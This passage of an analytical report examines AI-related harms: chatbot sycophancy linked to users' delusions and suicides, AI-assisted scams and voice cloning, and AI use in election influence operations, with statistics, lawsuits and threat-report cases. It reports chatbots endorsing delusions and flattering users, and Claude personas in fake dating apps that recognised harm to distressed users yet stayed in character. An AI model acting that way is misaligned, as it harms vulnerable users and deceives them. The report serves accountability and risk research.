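Return visits were no better at revealing harm. Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, came to believe that he was living in a simulation, and at one point spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT. In daily usage data, those hours would have looked like a sign that he was very satisfied with the product.

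His case does not appear to be isolated. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of research on AI-associated delusions, describes an analysis by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and conversations tended to continue after a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. The 19 users were unusual, and someone deep in a delusion may both attract endorsements and keep typing regardless of them. But if endorsing delusions does prolong conversations, a company that rewards long or frequent use will also reward this harmful behavior.

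OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. One simple way to test for it is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer moves toward that opinion.

In its defence, OpenAI said that far fewer people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier. That may be true of ChatGPT, but the company had seen such use of Replika, a companion app that ran on its technology in 2020. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed by how much vulnerable people trusted the app. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

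After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. People can have good reasons to dislike a cold chatbot, but the measure that had favoured HH was now counting against a safer model.

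### Østergaard's prediction

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published a warning in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, 19 months before the emails reached Altman. He had no usage data. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he calls his concern a "gut feeling" that came from trying chatbots himself.

He argued that a chatbot feels like a person although the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction could feed psychosis in people already prone to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed their ideas. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) describes his invented examples, such as a man who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and another who thinks he has devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. There were no verified cases at the time.

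This was a good prediction, and more specific than a general worry that chatbots are bad for mental health. Psychiatrists could use it to decide which patients to ask and what to ask about. He was less exact about the mechanism. In 2023 he attributed much of the risk to how real the conversation feels, but by 2025 he was stressing sycophancy, which he compared to a "belief confirmer". His warning is also a single forecast, chosen in hindsight.

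Monthly views of his article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. The rise followed the sycophantic update but also coincided with a burst of press coverage, so it may not have been a warning signal. Many of the new readers had probably just heard about the subject, like the healthy people who searched for flu because it was in the news. The letters he received from users and their relatives were more informative because they described particular episodes. In many of these, long chat sessions had turned unusual ideas into firm convictions.

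Nobody can calculate a lead time for it, because no independent measure shows when, or whether, chatbot-related delusions became widespread.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

The largest numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of users who showed signs of a crisis in a given week. The table applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week* (2025) reported.

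| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

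The figure for psychosis and mania is particularly sensitive to error. OpenAI said it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it gave no error rate. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 3,000, false positives would account for about 270,000 of the 560,000. Missed cases would make the true number higher. The clinicians who helped OpenAI judge the model's answers agreed only 71–77% of the time, so even experts find these conversations hard to classify.

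The estimates can't show whether ChatGPT caused users' psychosis or mania or merely reflects illness already in the population, because a weekly snapshot would look the same in both cases. Some people responded as though ChatGPT had driven half a million users mad. But among 800 million people, many would have psychosis or mania in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist, and some people with these conditions would talk to a chatbot about them.

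OpenAI's estimates don't show what happened in the spring, because its team took the sample after releasing GPT-5 in August, when the default model was already less sycophantic. If the company still held suitable conversations from before and after the March update, it could run the same classifier on both and follow the same users from one period to the other. It published no such comparison, and warned that its future figures might not be comparable with these.

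A comparison group would be better still, and OpenAI had one in April, because an A/B test assigns versions to users at random. If more people showed signs of delusion with HH than with the old version, illness that was already there could not explain the difference. Suppose the weekly rate was $p_1=0.07\%$ with the old version and HH doubled it to $p_2=0.14\%$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

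$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 34{,}000$$

users. That is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of them, though a rise of only a tenth would take about 2.4 million users per group, and an inaccurate classifier would increase both numbers. The test would also have to last long enough. Clinicians describe people drifting into delusions over days or weeks, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, so a trial that ended after a few days could miss most of the harm.

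### Danish patient records

Østergaard and two colleagues looked for evidence outside the companies. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* reports their search of records from September 2022 to June 2025 for nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish regional psychiatric service. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of these words, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read every note independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

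They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 cases), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

The 38 out of 54,000 psychiatric patients also come to 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence and does not confirm OpenAI's figure. The 38 are patients whose doctors or nurses happened to write about a harmful use over almost three years, while OpenAI's figure is the share of all ChatGPT users who showed possible symptoms in one week.

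The study probably undercounts cases, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Notes that mentioned chatbots became more frequent over time, but he attributes part of that rise to growing awareness among staff. The researchers also could not know what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

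The records do show that clinicians were seeing such cases. Until then, reports of them had come almost entirely from journalists and online forums. Individual case reports can add detail about cause. Augustin and colleagues describe the first published clinical report of a new psychosis associated with a chatbot, in which the patient relapsed after using the chatbot again. The relapse would be strong evidence that the chatbot was a cause if the patient hadn't also stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

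Whether chatbots cause new illness or worsen existing illness affects what a company should do. If they mainly worsen existing illness, doctors can warn the patients they already treat, as Østergaard recommends. If they also cause delusions in healthy people, as Brooks alleges happened to him, doctors won't know whom to warn, and the company has to build protection into the product.

### The lawsuits

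Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company was responsible for his death. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. In December a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies to demand stronger safeguards, as ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported.

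On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, since "yes" is often the right answer.

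Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made unfounded safety claims while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan suicide or violence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement.

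OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the incidents in the suits may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

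NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most of the private plaintiffs claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, on 13 May 2024, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries instead trace the change in ChatGPT's behaviour to a series of updates in early 2025. If the plaintiffs are right, the problem had existed for almost a year when OpenAI's leaders received the emails.

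OpenAI's internal records could help settle this. On 12 June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed the company for documents on how it keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The A/B results for each version would show how much more often people came back to it, but someone would have to review the conversations to count how many of those people were losing touch with reality.

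## Scams and cloned voices

On 23 January 2023, ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, released a trial version of a tool that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Within days, users of the forum 4chan were posting clips in which familiar voices, such as the actress Emma Watson's, appeared to read racist or violent texts. On 30 January, ElevenLabs said it was seeing a growing number of misuse cases. It soon limited voice cloning to paying customers and released a program to recognise audio made with its software.

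The 4chan clips were abusive pranks, not scams. Evidence about fraud followed within two months. In February, a Motherboard reporter used an ElevenLabs copy of his own voice to pass his bank's telephone security check. In March, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, warned of scammers who clone a person's voice and phone the family, pretending to be that person in trouble.

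In the best-known later case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, in which a voice like President Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. A political consultant had commissioned the recording from a magician, who said he had made it with ElevenLabs' software. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million. The call came almost exactly a year after the first clips, but one incident isn't enough to tell when voice fraud became widespread.

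In June 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of about 200 incidents in which people had misused generative AI. They took the incidents from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by tactic. Imitating real people and fabricating evidence were the most common tactics, and most of the incidents required little technical skill. Relying on media reports probably affected the ranking, because journalists are more likely to report an imitation of a president than a scammer's use of a chatbot to translate a text message. The AI companies' own records show a great deal of translation.

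### Scam centres and romance scams

OpenAI's threat reports, which like Anthropic's also cover propaganda and hacking, began in February 2024 and first described scam networks a year later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes one scam operation, called "Wrong Number" and probably based in Cambodia. It offered people high pay for trivial work, such as more than $5 for liking a TikTok video, and then asked them for a deposit to unlock their earnings. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate between Chinese and languages including English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. One of its text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. Some people had clearly paid, because they were demanding refunds, but OpenAI could not tell how many.

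The October edition, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covered networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One Cambodian network invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their trades. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate it in one block. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT for scheduling and for assigning desks and dormitory places. OpenAI concluded that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale, and that most were adding it to scams they already ran.

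Alongside these cases, OpenAI gave a more reassuring estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it to run them. It did not explain how it measured either use, or whether it counted messages, conversations or people. The two uses are also hard to compare, because checking a suspicious text protects one person, while a scammer can send the same fraudulent text to thousands. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognises, and a scammer's request to translate a friendly message looks the same as anyone else's.

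Taken literally, the estimate implies at least hundreds of thousands of scam uses a month. OpenAI said that people used ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If that means at least 2 million checks, and checks outnumber scam uses by at most three to one, there were at least about 670,000 scam uses a month. Many of those uses could have been to translate a single sentence, so the figure doesn't show how many people lost money.

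Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that wrote replies for romance scammers, who pretend to be in love with their targets. The bot had over 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its emotionally intelligent model. These users were the bot's customers, so the figure does not directly measure the number of victims. Anthropic found the bot through a lead from an independent researcher.

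A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Chinese studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 Claude-powered personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The apps targeted users in the United States, who had a message quota and could buy more messages. The studio also used real people, about one for every three personas, who were paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

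Claude's personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours would produce 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people typing every day to match that. This scale is the clearest evidence in the threat reports of what AI adds to a scam. But Anthropic didn't report how much money users lost, and it warned that its published cases were the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

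Operations like these apps are also hard to spot from individual conversations. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and neither the charges nor the claim that every user was human appeared in the exchanges. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who were seriously ill or distressed, but stayed in character.

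### The "Date Bait" operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one romance scam, which it calls "Date Bait", in enough detail to distinguish what the AI did from what the scam's staff did. The scam was a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and very probably operated from Cambodia.

The scammers used ChatGPT to help write social media advertisements, and paid to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, staff and automated replies both played the receptionist and steered him to a fake dating platform, where AI-generated announcements congratulated nonexistent clients on winning prizes.

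Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over, a member of staff who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". Finally, the scammers invented extra fees to extract one large payment, and blocked him when he had sent as much as he could. They also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to compile daily reports with their estimate of how much they could still take from each man.

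People therefore chose the targets, paid for the advertising, handled the money and decided when to stop. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason the scam attracted anyone, so a social media company may have been better placed than OpenAI to stop it.

There are effectively no known victims. OpenAI first states that the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later writes more cautiously that the scammers' messages suggested they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. It could not verify either claim, and only the targets who paid would be victims. OpenAI reproduces just one demand for money, and it converts the 20.5 million rupiah demanded to $12,000 when the sum was worth about $1,200.

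### What victims report losing

Hardly any of those Indonesian men would appear in the best-known fraud statistics, which come from the United States and Britain. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% in a year. For the first time, it marked complaints that involved AI, which numbered 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, PPC Land reported.

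The table compares losses in complaints that mention AI with all losses of the same type. The figures come from PPC Land, an IC3 brochure and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), and the shares are calculated from them.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
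| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.6% |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The threat reports describe AI's role most fully in romance scams, but these scams have one of the lower shares. Scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency accounted for just over $5 million, or about one dollar in every 4,000.

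These shares depend mainly on what victims noticed. IC3 marks a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentions AI, and a man who thinks he is chatting with a receptionist will not mention a chatbot. Many victims don't even know that they are being cheated. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were being drawn into cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% had no idea. If AI plays a part in a share $q$ of losses, and victims mention it in a share $d$ of those, then, ignoring mistaken mentions,

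$$q \times d \approx 4.3\%$$

AI is involved in about 9% of losses if victims of AI-assisted scams mention it half the time, and in 43% if they mention it one time in ten. Nobody has measured how often these victims mention AI, so both estimates fit the data.

IC3 recorded what people wrote in their complaints and did not confirm it, though SecureWorld describes AI's role in some of these losses as confirmed and calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling." Someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading" scheme could mention AI even if the scammers never used any, and a victim may mistake a good mimic on a bad line for a voice clone. The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, because the threat reports describe a lot of AI use that victims could not have seen, but the complaints alone don't prove it.

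The use of AI in a scam doesn't mean that AI caused the loss. The "Wrong Number" scammers could have used an older translation program, and their first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram apparently didn't come from ChatGPT. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how much the same scammers would have stolen without it.

The other main sources don't separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. The FTC (2026) put reported fraud losses at about $16 billion in 2025, around 25% more than in 2024. In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance tracks authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending money. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reported that losses from this type of fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, and that investment scams rose 40% to £221.5 million. Romance scams rose 23%, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's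 *UK fraud losses reach four-year high*. UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a separate case, so one person may be counted more than once.

### Fraud that was already rising

A sceptic can argue that fraud was growing long before anyone cloned a voice with ElevenLabs, and complaint totals support this. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* noted that complaints to IC3 rose from 288,000 in 2015 to more than a million in 2025, with a jump during the Covid pandemic.

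The FTC's figures for scam losses grew faster before AI tools became common. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives a rise of nearly 430% since 2020, which implies losses of about $3 billion in 2020. Losses were about $10 billion in 2023, so they grew by an average of roughly 49% a year between 2020 and 2023, and by 26% a year between 2023 and 2025. Losses to imposter scams, the category in which cloned voices should matter most, tripled between 2020 and 2025, while total losses grew about fivefold.

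British losses are even harder to blame on AI. Losses from authorised payments in 2025 were slightly below the £583.2 million lost in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, according to figures in City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. British and American scammers can use the same chatbots, so other factors must explain a lot of the difference between the two countries' trends, such as how banks check payments and how many victims pay in cryptocurrency. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported that UK Finance credited better detection and growing public awareness for a 20% fall in the number of British cases in 2024.

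One American figure looks more like an effect of AI. In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More persuasive scams would have that effect, but so would a change in who reports, for instance if people stopped reporting scams they had seen through. Total losses rose by only 25% while the number of people losing money rose by about 40%, so the average loss fell by around a tenth, which doesn't suggest that chatbots were talking people out of larger sums.

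AI may still have made a difference, because losses might have levelled off without it. Criminals also keep returning to these tools after companies ban them, which suggests that they find the tools useful. Rising totals are not evidence of an AI effect, but that doesn't mean the effect is small.

### Kind, timing and scale

The early records were best at predicting which kinds of scam would occur. The ElevenLabs clips showed in January 2023 that strangers would imitate real people as soon as the software let them, and within two months the FTC turned this into a specific warning about family-emergency scams. The threat reports were right that scammers would use chatbots for romance, investment and job scams, but these were already large businesses, so a forecaster with no usage data could have guessed this. The reports were useful mainly for their details, which can help an advertising company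 look for the accounts behind a fake dating agency or help a bank recognise a string of rising payments for "tasks".

The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to warn of scams. The dating apps were busy in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't describe them until September. In February 2026 OpenAI described another Cambodian scam, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. The FBI had published an alert about it in August 2025. The FBI's general alert on AI and fraud (IC3, 2024) also came two months before OpenAI's first scam case. In it, the FBI advised people to hang up and call the organisation back on a number they had looked up themselves, which works equally well against a cloned voice and a human mimic.

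The reports gave no usable estimate of scale because they counted personas, messages and targets, while the FBI and the banks count money lost. When a company bans a scam network, it often holds payment details that the scammers pasted into their prompts, and police could link the two kinds of data by matching these details with victims' complaints. Investigators could also take a random sample of complaints and examine the messages and recordings for signs of AI, instead of relying on victims to notice it.

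Scammers could already find plenty of English speakers, so cheap translation should help them least in the United States and Britain and most in places where few of them spoke the language. If AI is increasing scams, the rise should therefore be steepest among speakers of languages like Kinyarwanda, Haitian Creole and Indonesian. Neither the FBI nor UK Finance is counting scams among those speakers.

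## Election influence operations

The threat reports that describe scam networks also cover influence operations, which are deceptive campaigns to sway public opinion, usually run by people who hide their involvement. Sexual deepfakes spread despite early counts that few people acted on. In contrast, many people expected serious harm to elections in 2024, but the companies' records suggested that the harm was small.

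### The 2024 forecasts and OpenAI's counts

In 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that he was "nervous" about what generative AI could do to election integrity, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is being used to disrupt elections around the world, OpenAI warns*. Commentators expected 2024 to be the "first AI election". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts warned that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood American voters.

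In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five operations, none of which seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. By October the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, a total that includes hackers. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) found election content in only four of them:

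- An Iranian operation wrote articles and comments about the US election, alongside Gaza and Scottish independence.
- A network in Rwanda commented on that country's elections and nothing else.
- An Israeli company briefly commented on the elections in India.
- An operation called "A2Z", which mainly concerned Azerbaijan, also commented on European politics.

OpenAI did not see any of the four operations go viral or build a lasting audience. Most of the Iranian, Rwandan and A2Z posts that it traced received few or no likes, shares or comments. Of all the cases in the October report, a hoax *about* the use of AI had the widest reach.

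### Grading an operation's reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade the reach of influence operations on the six-step Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. An operation moves up the scale as its material spreads further from the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake grassroots tweets in Kenya |
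| Two | Several platforms, but no breakout into communities of real people | OpenAI's four election networks of 2024 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", a content farm linked to Russia |
| Four | Mainstream media | A Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic |
| Five and Six | Still wider public exposure | None of the cases described here |

One example is a network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write or rewrite articles for about 70 fake local news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The operation was a Category Two. It ran on its own websites as well as on X, which puts it above Category One, but Category Three would require real communities to pick up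 the material, and Anthropic found little engagement from real readers and no spread beyond the network's own accounts.

That grade did not depend on the number of articles, and ten times as many would still have been a Two. Publication in a few regional newspapers could have made it a Four. "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending a Russian whom Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader, typically drew fewer than ten reactions to its Facebook posts. But some Argentine news sites published its articles, so OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four. "Fish Food" got only a high Three, although one of its tweets had more than 150,000 views. A higher category therefore doesn't always mean a larger audience, and the scale does not measure whether people believed the content.

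The companies also seem to apply the scale differently. Anthropic rated a fake-news operation in Bangladesh a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. The operation seems closer to a Two under OpenAI's definition.

### Whether "little effect" was a sound reading

An AI company can see people making content, but not whether that content changes anyone's mind. Anthropic acknowledges that once an operation goes live, it can no longer see the activity itself and relies on public evidence and other companies' data. Content that reaches few people may still persuade those who see it. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which people rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos.

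The finding that most posts got little response is limited evidence that an operation reached few people, because a few posts can account for nearly all of its audience. A "Fish Food" user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI found no viral election posts in 2024, which is better evidence of limited reach than the response to a typical post.

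Four networks are also very few to generalise from. If each had an independent chance $p$ of breaking out, the chance that all four would fail is $(1-p)^4$. This falls to 5% only when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.53$$

The four operations were not a random sample, because OpenAI could count only operations that used its own models and that it caught. Even if they had been, their failure would not have ruled out a one-in-two chance that the next operation would succeed.

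Monitoring may also have caused some of the failures. OpenAI stopped the Israeli company's comments on India within 24 hours of the first one. After A2Z lost access to ChatGPT, its known accounts stopped posting for the duration of the election periods in the EU, Britain and France.

Researchers with no access to OpenAI's logs reached a similar conclusion, which is the best reply to these objections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied, according to VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem, and some of its examples were not deceptive. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to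 voters. Deceptive fakes also circulated, including the imitation of President Biden in New Hampshire, but nobody showed that they had decided an election.

These studies counter the suspicion that OpenAI was playing down misuse of its own product. They are less useful for judging persuasion, because a collection of fakes doesn't show how voters reacted to them. One person interviewed by NPR (2024) thought the damage was more diffuse, a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" that led people to give up. NPR also described an Indonesian party, Golkar, that used AI to make a video of the dead dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates. Golkar's deputy chairman posted the video himself, so a count of covert networks would not have included it. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, was then elected president, but that doesn't show that the video won him votes.

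"Little effect" was therefore a reasonable description of 2024. It was a poor basis for a forecast.

### Planted articles and other models

Four months after the October 2024 report, OpenAI described a Chinese actor that had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets, the first time it had seen a Chinese actor do this. In February 2026, OpenAI described "No Bell", an operation probably run from Russia that placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who apparently does not exist. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 invented stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Legitimate outlets published some of them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

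An operator who plants an article in a newspaper doesn't need to build an audience, because the newspaper already has one. AI helps by writing copy that an editor will accept, in a language the operator may not write well.

The February 2026 report also shows that a ban or a refusal may achieve little. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user uploaded described teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because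 the user returned for help with the reports.

The campaign did badly. OpenAI found YouTube videos from it with no more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user reported that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. These figures support the reassuring reading better than most of the 2024 evidence does, because an operator reporting on their own unit has more reason to exaggerate its success than to hide it.

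According to the user, the unit also targeted individual critics as well as trying to persuade the public. The user described filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and sending one target terrorist images, and claimed that some critics had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm most of this. If it is true, the harm fell on a few people the operators wanted to silence, and neither view counts nor the Breakout Scale would measure it.

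### Anthropic's 2026 cases

Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026 and graded eight of them: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Half of the graded operations were above Category Two, a level that none of OpenAI's election networks had passed in 2024. This shows that influence operations can exceed Category Two, but it doesn't establish a trend, because a different company did the grading and chose its most notable cases.

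An Istanbul company built a platform for use in Malaysia that combined voter records for all 222 parliamentary constituencies with about a thousand fake X accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, so a high view count can be as misleading as a low one. In Moldova, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik used Claude to help write articles, and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic found only one exact match for the editor's output, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

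In Kenya, someone asked Claude for pro-government tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. Anthropic found the account through a tip from OpenAI, which had seen a banned user returning to its own service. This suggests that operators move between companies and that companies can track them by sharing information, though nobody can send such a tip about a model running on a private computer.

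Most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no real engagement. The exceptions were operations backed by a broadcaster. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Like the follower counts in "Fish Food", this suggests that an operator's access to an audience matters more than the supply of text, which AI has made easy to produce.

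### The 2026 midterms

The largest change in the American midterms of November 2026 came from paid advertising. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large because they had spent at most about $62,000 in the 2024 cycle. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*) had counted $80 million, less than half of the final sum, and found that many of the advertisements did not disclose the use of AI.

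Foreign operators were also active. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts, probably from China, that wrote posts opposing the construction of American data centres. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a self-styled expert body called the International Burke Institute. But a forecaster who watched only covert networks would have missed the advertising boom, because campaigns and their allies can make advertisements without hiding from an AI company.

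Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans lost heavily. These results make a large effect unlikely but can't exclude a small one, because Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. Measuring a shift of one or two points would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see a given advertisement. Republican strategists also told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, so the results of the first $187 million may not predict those of later spending.

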